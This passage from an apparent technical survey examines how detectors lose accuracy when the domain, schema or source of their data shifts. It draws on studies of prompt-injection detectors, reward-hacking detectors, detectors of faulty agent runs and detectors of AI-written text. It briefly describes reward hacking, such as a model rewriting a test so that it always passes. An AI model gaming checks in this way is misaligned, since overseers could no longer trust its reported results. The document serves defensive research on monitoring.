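Removing all 14 features changed average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and compensate for the removed ones, but does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

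#### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to improve performance on left-out datasets, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Remedy | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|
| Make it harder for a second classifier to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
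| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and ordinary prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The first remedy resembles the table adaptation that Kindji and colleagues used for synthetic data. The remedy's average gain was small, but accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap.

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset from the activations, suggests why the others failed. It lowered accuracy on InjecAgent by 34.4 points and raised accuracy on a set of email attacks by 21.4, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. If the directions carried only the dataset's identity, removing them should have helped. They also contained 9.2% of the attack probe's weights, measured by norm, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset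 partly overlaps with information about attacks, so removing one also damages the other.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a partial remedy that doesn't change the training data. After the user's prompt, they add a short instruction asking the language model to classify the input, and they apply the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. On nine left-out datasets with attacks, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored close to the maximum.

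The instruction worked almost as well when it named the classes "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign", with gains of 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. An instruction only to read the message carefully did little on average. Asking the model to classify seems to make its internal representations of attacks from different datasets more similar. David and Fomin compared each dataset's attacks with one shared pool of ordinary prompts, so their gains can't simply be subtracted from the 8.4-point inflation in the earlier experiment. They do not claim to have closed the gap.

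### Reward-hacking detectors on new sources

Reward hacking means satisfying a measure of success without doing the intended task, as when a model rewrites a test so that it always passes. *RH-Detect* includes an experiment on whether detectors of this behaviour transfer between sources. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer "yes" or "no" on five of six datasets of free-form responses, then tested it on the sixth. They held out each dataset in turn, with three random seeds each time.

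Some of the datasets contain both a hacking and an honest response to the same prompt, so the researchers grouped examples by a hash of the prompt to keep each pair on the same side of a split. They also checked that no prompt from a left-out source appeared in training. However, an exact hash can't catch paraphrased prompts.

The table gives AUROC on each left-out source:

| Source left out | Model that wrote the responses | Check on the labels | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the other five |
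|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | o4-mini | Fixed rule | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 0.745 | **0.984** |
| Matonski | GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | Several | Human | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Human | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | GPT-4o | Language model | 0.869 | **0.729** |
| Average | | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Fine-tuning raised the average by 0.036 and improved the mean score on five of the six sources, although the gain on TRACE was about as large as the variation between seeds. On School of Reward Hacks, it lowered AUROC to 0.140 below the original model's, because the detector had learned something from the other sources that misled it. Leaving out this source also removed the most training data, but a smaller training set would explain only a smaller gain.

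Difficulty can't explain the result either. When all six sources were in training, the same method had an AUROC of 0.997 on unseen prompts. School of Reward Hacks supplies about 40% of the examples, so in a test set with the same mix, about 16% of the pairs that AUROC compares would come entirely from that source. Even if all the ranking errors fell among those pairs, AUROC within School of Reward Hacks would be about 0.98. Its target-side drop is therefore roughly 0.25 or more.

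The reason for the drop is less clear, because leaving out School of Reward Hacks changes the task, the style of hacking and who wrote the responses all at once. It is the only source that combines short tasks, prompts that openly state an exploitable metric, and responses by GPT-4o.

Missing text may also explain the low scores on TRACE. The detector could read only 4,096 tokens, so it lost the middle of any longer record. The number of shortened examples in each training set implies that this happened to nearly every TRACE record, so the detector may have lacked the evidence it needed both before and after fine-tuning.

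Fine-tuning improved the ranking but made the probabilities less reliable. Average log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.550 to 1.373. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with School of Reward Hacks left out, rewarding the model for giving accurate probabilities after reasoning in writing. AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.879, but this was a single run and the gain was not statistically significant.

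### Changing only the agent

The drop was much smaller in *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which changed the agent and kept the rest of the source fixed. The paper studied agents that complete a task but do something wrong on the way, such as writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity in the request. The researchers collected 31,264 runs by six agent models on tasks from one tool-use benchmark and converted every run into the same format, a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled the training and test data using a single prompt.

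A Gemma 3 12B detector fine-tuned on runs by all six agents had an F1 of 0.793 on the 455 test runs by gpt-oss-20B. Another detector, trained without any runs by that agent, had an F1 of 0.767 on the same test runs, a drop of 0.026.

The drop is too small to distinguish from zero. The second detector flagged 73 of the 455 runs, the same number that are labelled faulty. Given its F1, it must have caught 56 faulty runs and raised 17 false alarms. Catching three more, with no extra false alarms, would have removed almost all of the difference. Each detector was also trained only once.

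The test was reasonably demanding because the held-out agent was not one of the three Qwen models among the six agents. Holding out a Qwen model would have left two closely related models in training. But the result covers only one unfamiliar agent, and the common format removed some of the layout differences found in raw records.

The test also leaves the annotators' standards unchanged. If DeepSeek consistently mislabels some kind of behaviour, a detector can learn the same mistake and still score well on an unfamiliar agent. Liu and colleagues checked 300 test labels against human judgements and found 93.3% agreement on whether a run was faulty. But the humans considered 275 of those runs normal, so a labeller that called every run normal would have agreed with them 91.7% of the time.

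For the office assistant, this suggests testing a new agent and a new annotation team separately. The developer could have the original team label the new agent's calls, then have the new team label the same calls. A drop in performance on the first set of labels would come from the new agent, and any further change on the second set would come from the new annotators.

### Telling the classifier the source

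If sources follow different labelling conventions, a developer can try giving the classifier a marker that identifies the source of each input. Jha (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity*, did this with a corrected version of PIIBench, which has ten source datasets and 82 types of personal information. Some of the merged types still overlap, such as "username" and "user name", and the marker could in principle help a model choose between them.

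Jha fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa in three ways. The direct version received only the text. The second version trained on a mix of the datasets, with a marker at the start of each text naming its dataset, and predicted one of ten broad groups before choosing the exact type. The third kept the marker and the groups but trained on one family of datasets after another. On all 100,002 test records, F1 was 0.646 for the direct version and 0.589 for the second. The third version's F1 was 0.277 on 5,000 of those records, which Jha attributes to the model forgetting the earlier families.

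The version with the marker did worse even on the overlapping pair, with F1 falling from 0.529 to 0.419 on "username" and from 0.869 to 0.860 on "user name". It did better on 28 of the 82 types, most clearly on web cookies, where F1 rose from 0.181 to 0.575, but its F1 on cryptocurrency addresses fell from 0.864 to 0.001. Jha trained each version only once and introduced the marker together with the broad groups, so the results don't show whether the marker caused the overall loss or the changes on individual types.

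The test records came from the same ten datasets as the training records, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new source. Jha's design uses a general marker for text from other sources. Unless training includes that marker, it could cause the same trouble as the "unknown" tool marker did in the study of hijacked agents.

A more specific marker has the same limitation when the source is new. In *Beyond Demographics*, adding a rater's identity or demographic attributes to the text brought negligible gains for unseen raters. The model can't infer a rater's standards from an unfamiliar name. In a collection like Fomin's, a source marker could even be harmful, because it would reveal the label for eleven of the seventeen datasets.

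A fairer test would train the same model with and without the marker, leave out each dataset in turn, and use the general marker for the omitted dataset. Some training records would also need the general marker, so that the model learns to work when the source isn't specified.

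## What does comparing the drops show about what a model has learned?

A single drop has many possible causes, but comparing several drops for the same classifier can rule some of them out. If the office assistant's classifier does well on travel requests and badly on new tools, it probably doesn't depend much on banking vocabulary. The ideal comparison would test one classifier on domain, schema and source shifts separately, with everything else held fixed. Published comparisons tend to cover only some of these shifts, and many of their tests change several things at once.

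### New fields and new formats

*PIDS-Bench* trained three prompt-injection detectors on the same 27,093 prompts: a linear classifier that counts words and word pairs, and two fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. Its domain test uses prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming. Its structural test changes the prompts' format, for example by wrapping them in structured data, so it is closer to a schema shift.

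| Detector | F1, in-distribution | F1, new fields | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, security-related prompts | False alarms, security-related prompts in new formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 0.951 | 5% | 41% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | **0.889** | 2% | 47% | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 0.960 | 1% | 38% | 81% |

DistilBERT scored lower on the new fields because it missed many attacks in programming and raised many false alarms in law. It caught only 44% of the attacks in programming, compared with at least 99% in medicine, law and finance. In law, it flagged 25% of the harmless texts, compared with 3% or less in the other fields, although the figure for law varied widely between training runs.

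The word-counting classifier also flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts, so words and word pairs alone can cause such false alarms. But it caught 92% of the attacks in programming. Those attacks must still have contained telltale wording, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole reason that DistilBERT missed them. DistilBERT read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt, which may have cut off some attacks. The harmless texts also came from four collections that appear nowhere else in the benchmark, such as cases from the European Court of Human Rights, so part of the effect may come from the source rather than the field.

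In the structural test, all three detectors flagged about 80% of the harmless prompts, but the new formats caused only part of this. The harmless prompts all came from a set that discusses security or instructions innocently, and the detectors already flagged 38–47% of that set in its original form. DeBERTa's false-positive rate in the test was 80 points higher than on ordinary prompts. If the prompts chosen for the test are typical of the set, about 37 of those points came from their subject matter and 43 from the new formats. A different threshold would not have solved the problem with security-related prompts, because in one training run DeBERTa gave 32% of them a score of at least 0.9.

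### New topics and new benchmarks

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared new topics with new benchmarks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MAGE, a collection of texts by people and 27 language models on ten topics. To test on new topics, they left each topic out of training in turn and kept the same language models. To test on new benchmarks, they applied a detector trained on all of MAGE to other collections.

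| Test | AUROC | Machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.982 | 80% |
| New topic, average of ten | 0.934 | 59% |
| New benchmark: IntelLabs | 0.931 | 53% |
| New benchmark: MIRAGE | 0.787 | 24% |
| New benchmark: FAID | 0.718 | **4%** |
| New benchmark: HC3, average of five topics | 0.988 | 90% |

New benchmarks usually lowered the detector's performance more than new topics did, but the ranges overlap. On the worst topic, news articles from the XSum collection, the detector had an AUROC of 0.825 and a recall of 27%, well below its results on IntelLabs. It did better on HC3, an early collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, than on MAGE itself, possibly because HC3 is easy.

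The other three benchmarks are not especially hard either, since detectors trained on them caught between 78% and 99.9% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate. The target-side drops, which compare the MAGE detector with those detectors, are 47 points on IntelLabs, 54 on MIRAGE and 89 on FAID. A new benchmark can bring new topics, language models and human writers, so these drops don't show which change caused them. Even the topic test doesn't completely isolate the effect of topic, because MAGE's topics correspond to existing collections, such as Yelp reviews, so a new topic also brings new human writers.

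On unseen topics, the detector gave 60% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. It may have learned to recognise the human writing in its training data and treated everything else as machine-written, but scores that rise for all unfamiliar text would produce the same false alarms. Resetting the threshold for each topic would correct a uniform rise. However, the detector still caught only 59% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, so it had also become worse at ranking machine texts above human ones.

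### New language models and new tasks

*CHORD* reports a different order for detectors of false answers. The experiments cover seven benchmarks, from trivia to programming, and eight language models from three families. In one test, the researchers trained detectors on two families and applied them to the third, using the same benchmark. In the other, they kept the language model fixed, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

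Four existing trained detectors had average AUROCs of 0.50–0.52 on a new model family, no better than guessing, but 0.64–0.68 on a new benchmark. The paper's own detector scored 0.804 on a new family and 0.780 on a new benchmark. Which shift is harder therefore depends on the detector, even with the same language models and questions.

The likely reason is that these detectors take a language model's activations as input, and the 500th number in one model's activations need not mean the same as the 500th in another's. A new language model therefore changes the input schema as well as the source. *CHORD* treats the contrast between the two tests as support for this explanation rather than proof, because the training sets also differ.

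A smaller experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained a simple network on activations from one language model and tested it on another. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was 0.47–0.52 with raw activations and 0.69–0.73 when they summarised the activations using the distances between tokens, layers and blocks of numbers. The answers and labels stayed the same, so the gain must come from how the detector received the information. Another check would be to have one fixed language model read every model's answers and give detectors only its activations. If ordinary detectors then worked on a new model's answers, the mismatch between different models' activations would explain most of their earlier failure.

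#### Reasoning traces and random seeds

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning really produced its answer, using 14,996 reasoning traces from eight language models in four areas of reasoning. Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 AUROC when the area, the language model or the language of the text changed. Translation lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.48.

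AUROC was also lower when the training and test language models were less alike. It was 0.58–0.66 on another model from the same family, 0.54–0.62 on an open model from a different family, and 0.52–0.60 when the transfer was from open models to commercial ones. Training on three or four models reduced the average gap from 0.18 to 0.14.

Mohammad and colleagues also counted how often a detector changed its verdict when they altered a trace in a way that should not matter, such as paraphrasing it. They had predicted that shift would account for a flip rate above 0.25. It accounted for only 0.05 for one existing detector and 0.07 for their own, because over 80% of the instability came from random seeds. That percentage covers only flipped verdicts, so it does not show that the losses in AUROC were mostly noise. But seeds matter enough that a tester needs repeated runs before ranking two shifts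 whose effects are as close as the two scores of *CHORD*'s detector, which differ by 0.024.

### Why the order of the shifts varies

These studies don't support a general ranking of shifts. A new benchmark was usually worse than a new topic for the MAGE detector, but for the existing detectors in *CHORD* a new benchmark was much less harmful than a new language model. In FAID, one of the benchmarks that Shen and colleagues used, new language models were less harmful than a new type of text. FAID's training data consist of student theses and paper abstracts written by people, by four families of language models, or by both together. A RoBERTa detector trained to distinguish these three kinds of authorship was 93.7% accurate in-distribution and 92.7% accurate on text from three new model families, but 72.7% accurate on essays from an English-language test.

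A new language model lowered the score of FAID's detector by one percentage point but reduced detectors in *CHORD* to chance. FAID's detector takes text as input, and different language models write in broadly similar ways, whereas the detectors in *CHORD* take activations. A tester who knows only that the "source" changed can't predict the size of the drop, because it also depends on what the classifier takes as input.

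Another likely reason is that FAID's training set has four families of language models but only two kinds of academic writing, so its detector had little chance to learn that the kind of writing is irrelevant. The essays were not especially hard, since accuracy on them rose to 91.5% after additional fine-tuning on a separate set of essays.

Shifts with the same name also differ in size, and there is no common unit for comparing them. *Evaluating Recabilities of Foundation Models* (2025), a benchmark for recommendation systems, found that fine-tuning on another dataset from the same domain did not always work better than fine-tuning on one from a different domain. The paper says this may be because the pairs that transferred well came from related companies. Conclusions about a kind of shift can also rest on a single dataset. In *Harmonizing the Deep* (2026), a fish detector's performance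 fell more when the omitted dataset had unusually sparse scenes than when it had unusual colours and habitats. The paper concludes that structural changes do more harm than visual ones, but it tested only one dataset of each kind.

Differences in test difficulty can make one kind of shift appear more damaging than another, even when nothing has failed to transfer. *From Relevance to Validity* tests tool selection in two ways, by leaving out each of 49 domains within one dataset and by leaving out each of four whole datasets. It measures performance with NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when suitable tools are nearer the top of a list. On ordinary lists of candidates, the trained method scored 0.873 on new domains and 0.746 on new datasets, a difference of 0.127.

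A plain search by text similarity, with no training on tool selection, scored 0.840 and 0.708, a difference of 0.132. Since this search had learned nothing from the training domains, its lower score must reflect the test data. The same may be true of the trained method. On lists with more misleading candidates, however, the trained method led the plain search by 0.36 on new domains but only 0.05 on new datasets. Some of what it learned may not have transferred, or the new datasets may have left less room for improvement, since the plain search did much better on them. The paper gives no in-distribution score, so a drop can't be calculated for either test.

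### From a pattern of drops to a learned feature

If a classifier relies on a feature and a shift removes it, the classifier's score should fall. A fall is weaker evidence that the classifier relied on that feature, because the shift usually changes other things too. Comparing drops across shifts helps because the proposed feature has to explain the small drops as well as the large ones. For example, a classifier that relied on tool names should do badly when the tools change but score about the same when the agent changes. The comparison should use target-side drops, since a training-side drop may mean only that the new data are harder.

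Even a complete set of drops may fit more than one explanation. Mohammad and colleagues prove a general version of this for detectors that see only how a model responds to a fixed set of interventions. Such a detector computes

D(M) = g(R(M))

where R(M) is the list of responses by model M and g turns the list into a score. If two models have the same list, they get the same score, even if their internal mechanisms differ. The same logic applies to a tester who knows only a classifier's scores on three shifted tests. Two classifiers with the same three scores may rely on different features, and more records of the same kinds would not distinguish them. The tester needs a new test on which the two explanations predict different results:

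| Largest drop | Likely reliance | Rival explanation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Words that accompanied errors in the old subject | The new subject requires knowledge that the classifier lacks | Change the topic words in familiar records but keep the errors |
| Schema | Tool names, field order or formatting | The old names supplied information that the new ones don't | Rename the tools in familiar records, with and without full definitions |
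| Source | The style of the old agent or the habits of its annotators | The new agent makes kinds of error that the old one didn't | Reword the old agent's text but keep its errors |

**Domain.** The developer can rewrite a bank record with a wrong amount as a hotel booking with the same wrong amount. A classifier that compares amounts should still detect the error. If it does, topic words are probably not the main problem. The developer can then add flight times to the real travel records to see whether the classifier missed errors such as overlapping flights because it lacked that information.

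Changing the names in a schema keeps the subject fixed, as masking did in the study of hijacked agents. If performance drops, testing whether full definitions restore it helps to show whether the model had memorised the old names or lacked context.

A drop under source shift may come from the new agent's writing style or from kinds of error missing from the training data. To test for style, the developer can have the new agent reword the free text in the old agent's calls, such as the body of an email, without changing whether each call is right. A lower score would point to style. To test the other explanation, the developer can score only the kinds of error that both agents make. If the drop then disappears, the training data probably lacked examples of the new agent's other errors.

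Changing the training data can also distinguish between possible explanations. *PIDS-Bench* added to the training set harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the security-related prompts written for the paper, but left many on similar prompts from public collections. If attack-like wording in general had caused all the false alarms, the extra training should have helped with both groups. A further breakdown suggests that attack-like structure was the main cause within each group and that the source had a smaller, separate effect. The paper did not test whether adding prompts from the public collections to the training data would remove the remaining false alarms.

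#### Lost features, misplaced boundaries and mismatched labels

Refitting only a classifier's final layer on new data tests whether its internal features still separate the classes. *FiSeR* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, refitted the final classifier on small samples from unfamiliar image collections. With 20 labelled images per class, its own detector reached an AUROC of 0.99. *FiSeR* concludes that the drop in performance came mainly from a mismatch between the final classifier and the new data. The result shows that useful features were available, but it doesn't show which features the original classifier had used. The new layer could have found a shortcut specific to the new collection.

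Differences between label schemas need a separate check. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested object detectors on photo datasets with different lists of classes. They scored the predictions with the original labels, then again after replacing each predicted label with the closest one in the new dataset. Replacing the labels consistently improved the scores, but only to a limited extent. The worst failures remained, which suggests that the main cause was a change in the images rather than mismatched labels.

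#### Counting changed verdicts

Comparing a classifier's verdicts on each record before and after an alteration can reveal reliance on a feature that doesn't show up in the average score. Suppose the office assistant's classifier gives higher scores to calls with longer email bodies. Lengthening some emails and shortening others would create some errors and correct others, so accuracy might barely change even if many individual verdicts changed.

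Let m be the distance between an example's score and the threshold, Δ the change in an irrelevant feature such as length, and γ the classifier's sensitivity to that feature. If Δ is equally likely to be positive or negative and doesn't depend on m, Mohammad and colleagues show that for small changes, approximately,

share of verdicts that flip ≥ ½ · P(|m| ≤ γ|Δ|)

The change flips a verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold, and half the time it moves the score away from the threshold instead. If scores are normally distributed around the threshold and the change moves each one by half a standard deviation, at least 19% of the verdicts flip. AUROC is a poor guide to this rate because it does not depend on how many scores lie near the threshold. If the detector's verdicts can vary between runs, the tester should also measure how many flip when only the seed changes.

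### Why separate drops may not add up

A classifier may have several ways to recognise the same error. Suppose one version of the office assistant's classifier uses two clues, one based on banking vocabulary and the other on familiar tool names. At the bank, each clue identifies 80% of the wrong calls, independently of the other, and either is enough to raise a flag, so the classifier catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of them.

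Another version compares the request with the call, which requires it to understand both the vocabulary and the tools. This comparison and a few simple checks together catch 90% of wrong calls. If either the vocabulary or the tools are unfamiliar, the comparison fails and only the simple checks work, which catch 30%. The figures are invented:

| | Either clue is enough: old tools | Either clue is enough: new tools | Both are needed: old tools | Both are needed: new tools |
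|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 96% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Travel | 80% | **0%** | 30% | **30%** |

For the version with two clues, each change alone lowers recall by 16 points. Adding the drops would predict a recall of 64% with both changes, but recall is actually 0%, because after a single change the model could still use the other clue. For the version that makes a comparison, each change alone lowers recall by 60 points, and both together also lower it by 60, because either change disables the same process.

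A small drop also doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a feature. The version with two clues loses only 16 points when the tools change, although it relies entirely on tool names once the vocabulary is unfamiliar. To detect this reliance, a tester has to remove the other clue as well.

FAID provides a real example, since its tests include new essays, new language models and both together. Shen and colleagues report the accuracy of their RoBERTa detector alongside published results for two others:

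| Detector | Neither changes | New domain | New language models | Both change | Sum of separate drops | Combined drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.7% | 72.7% | 92.7% | 67.7% | 22.0 | **26.0** |
| FAID's own detector | 95.6% | 62.8% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 35.1 | **29.0** |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 94.3% | 52.8% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 60.1 | **31.4** |

RoBERTa lost 4 points more than the separate drops predict, while the other two lost less than predicted. RoBERTa's discrepancy depends partly on the scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a disturbance that lowers it by one point near the top of the range may lower it by several in the middle. Testers can allow for this by using log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is accuracy. Adding the two drops on that scale predicts an accuracy of about 69.5% when both change, compared with 71.7% from adding percentage points. The observed accuracy was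 67.7%, so a little under half of the discrepancy remains, and variation between training runs could account for that.

The other two detectors did better when the domain and the language models changed together than when only the domain changed, and no change of scale can explain that. The new models' essays may have been easier for them to classify, or the test sets may have contained different proportions of human, machine and collaborative text. RoBERTa's lower accuracy on the combined test shows that the effect differed between detectors. However, Shen and colleagues used only the English part of FAID, so the published results for the other two detectors may cover different texts.

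*PIDS-Bench* has three of the four cells needed for a similar table. DeBERTa flagged 1% of harmless ordinary prompts, 38% of harmless security-related prompts, and 81% of security-related prompts in new formats. The missing cell is ordinary prompts in new formats. If the effects of topic and format are additive, DeBERTa should flag about 44% of these. If a new format raises the flag rate only for security-related prompts, the figure should stay close to 1%.

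## Do prompted general models lose less than fine-tuned classifiers?

Prompted general models often lose less when the data change, but they may also start from a much lower score. Suppose the office assistant's developer compares the fine-tuned classifier with a general model that receives the labelling rule in a prompt. These F1 scores are invented:

| | Bank records | Travel records | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
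| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.90 | **0.78** | 0.12 |
| Prompted general model | 0.76 | 0.73 | **0.03** |

The classifier loses four times as much and is still the better choice for the travel agency. In general,

lead after the shift = lead before the shift − (fine-tuned drop − prompted drop)

which here is 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05. The prompted model would overtake the classifier only if the difference between the two drops exceeded 0.14.

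The two drops also have different causes. The classifier was trained on the bank's records, so part of its drop may be a failure to transfer. The prompted model had no training on those records, so its score changes mainly because the travel records are harder or suit the prompt less well. A weak prompted model may also have a small drop because its score on the bank's records was already low.

### BOSS, an early comparison

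In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour prompting for unfamiliar data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced BOSS, a benchmark of five language tasks. Each task has one dataset for training and in-distribution testing and three shifted datasets. They compared small fine-tuned models with several general models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The table gives the in-distribution score and the average over the three shifted datasets, with gpt-3.5-turbo receiving instructions but no examples:

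| Task | Fine-tuned, in-distribution | Fine-tuned, shifted | Prompted, in-distribution | Prompted, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 85.6 | **73.3** |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 76.1 | **68.7** |
| Whether one text follows from another | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.8 | **48.9** |
| Finding names | 79.9 | **54.2** | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 93.1 | 50.8 | 81.2 | **54.2** |

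The fine-tuned models led on every in-distribution test, but gpt-3.5-turbo had the higher average on shifted data in four of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuned models for familiar data and general models, with examples in the prompt, for shifted data. The results were closer on individual datasets, where gpt-3.5-turbo without examples led on only eight of the fifteen shifted sets. The name-finding task shows the same pattern as the invented example. The fine-tuned model lost 26 points on shifted data and gpt-3.5-turbo gained 2, but the fine-tuned model still scored 16 points higher.

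Yuan and colleagues also chose the shifted datasets in a way that put fine-tuned models at a disadvantage. They trained a model on each in-distribution dataset, tested it on the candidates and gave priority to those where its score fell most. For film reviews, they chose one dataset over another partly because the model was 75% accurate on it and 93% accurate on the other. They did not select for the failures of general models. BOSS therefore probably overstates how much a fine-tuned model would lose on a typical new dataset.

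Some later results match those from BOSS. A prompted GPT-4o ranked queries on unseen databases better than any of Richardson's fine-tuned verifiers. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, Claude Haiku could assign the new intents for which RoBERTa had no output. In other studies, fine-tuned models did about as well as prompted ones.

### Small models trained on many datasets

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a single dataset can distort features a model learned in pretraining. Training on several datasets may reduce this distortion. Entity matching provides a test with varied training data. The task is to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera bag listed by two shops.

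Zhang, Groth and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into Cross-Dataset Entity Matching*, evaluated eight matchers on 11 datasets, which cover products, restaurants, music and academic citations, among other subjects. They used a leave-one-dataset-out test, removed the column names and shuffled the columns. The table gives the average F1 on unseen datasets for some of the matchers, with estimated running costs:

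| Model | Method | Average F1 | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 1.3 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | **87.5** | $0.01 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 87.4 | $15 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompted | 83.9 | $0.075 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 81.5 | $0.004 |
| BERT, 110 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 72.9 | **$0.003** |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted | 66.0 | $0.75 |

The fine-tuned LLaMA model matched GPT-4 at about 1/1,500 of the cost. This comparison uses December 2024 prices and assumes that the fine-tuned models run on a rented machine in constant use. It leaves out the cost of labelling data and training, so a developer with few records to check would save less. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that for ordinary text classification, fine-tuned models often matched or beat prompted ones at a tenth to a hundredth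 of the cost and delay.

The averages are nearly equal, but the gaps on individual datasets are large. GPT-4 led the fine-tuned LLaMA model by 20 points on one set of web products and by 8 on electronics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that product listings contain specialised and often ungrammatical language, which a larger model is more likely to have seen in pretraining. The fine-tuned model led by 13 points on beers and 19 on music, although both models' music scores varied widely between runs.

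Zhang and colleagues did not report in-distribution scores, so neither model's drop can be calculated. Their results show which model does better on a new dataset, which is the more practical question. They did not train the same matcher on one dataset for comparison, so the results don't show how much the variety of training data helped.

### The same model with and without fine-tuning

Fine-tuned and prompted models usually differ in size and pretraining, and either could affect how well they transfer. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, avoided this problem by testing the same four language models both fine-tuned and prompted. The models sorted corporate texts about climate change into four classes, including governance and risk management. The training texts came from companies' annual and sustainability reports. The new source was 593 passages from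 example disclosures listed by the task force that defined the classes. These passages are shorter and more direct than the reports.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The prompted versions received a short official definition of each class. The table gives macro-F1:

| Language model | Prompted, reports | Prompted, new source | Fine-tuned, reports | Fine-tuned, new source |
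|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.525 | 0.605 | 0.733 | **0.666** |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.710 | **0.655** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.642 | **0.661** | 0.703 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.661 | 0.707 | **0.663** |
| Average | 0.577 | 0.636 | 0.713 | **0.659** |

On the new source, the average fell by 0.054 for the fine-tuned versions and rose by 0.059 for the prompted ones, so fine-tuning's lead shrank from 0.136 to 0.023. All of the remaining lead came from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the two models that were weakest when prompted.

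The rise in the prompted scores suggests that the new source was easier. If so, the training-side drop understates what the fine-tuned models lost by training on reports. A smaller experiment with two of the models supports this. Models fine-tuned on reports scored 0.717 on reports and 0.699 on the new source, a training-side drop of 0.018. Models fine-tuned on the new source scored 0.749 there, so the target-side drop was 0.050. The 0.050 may be too low, because the models trained on the new source had fewer than half as many examples.

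Li and colleagues also compared ClimateBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the same reports, with eleven prompted models. On reports, ClimateBERT scored 0.710, higher than all eleven when they had the short definitions. On the new source, it scored 0.648, and six of the eleven scored higher.

#### Prompts can also fit one source

The wording of the prompt changed which method scored higher on the new source. When Li and colleagues gave the four prompted models longer definitions, their average there rose from 0.636 to 0.663, slightly above the fine-tuned average of 0.659. But on reports, the longer definitions lowered the average from 0.577 to 0.563, so a developer who had only labelled reports would have chosen the shorter definitions. The fine-tuned models had been given only the names of the classes, and adding the short definitions at test time raised their average on the new source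 to 0.673.

A prompted model's drop in performance depends on its prompt as well as its pretraining, because examples in the prompt can help on one source and not on another. Across the eleven models, adding eight randomly chosen passages from the reports raised macro-F1 by 0.029 on reports and 0.023 on the new source. Choosing passages whose wording resembled the text to be classified raised it by 0.080 on reports but by just 0.005 on the new source. In the entity-matching study, hand-picked examples from other datasets lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's average F1 from 66.0 to 58.8 but raised GPT-4's from 87.4 to 88.3.

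### Different failures in detecting personal data

A prompted model can also have both the largest drop and the highest score. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested three detectors of personal information on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, which had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The first, spaCy, is a neural network trained to find names and places. Presidio adds pattern-matching rules to spaCy, and Qwen2.5-3B is a small, prompted general model. F1 fell from 0.755 on the tidy texts to 0.691 on the messy ones for spaCy, from 0.818 to 0.762 for Presidio and from 0.921 to 0.848 for Qwen.

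These totals are not directly comparable, because Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each detector only on the types of information that it fully supports. For spaCy that meant people and locations, while Qwen's score also covered easier types such as email addresses. Recall for each type, on tidy and then messy text, shows where the detectors differ:

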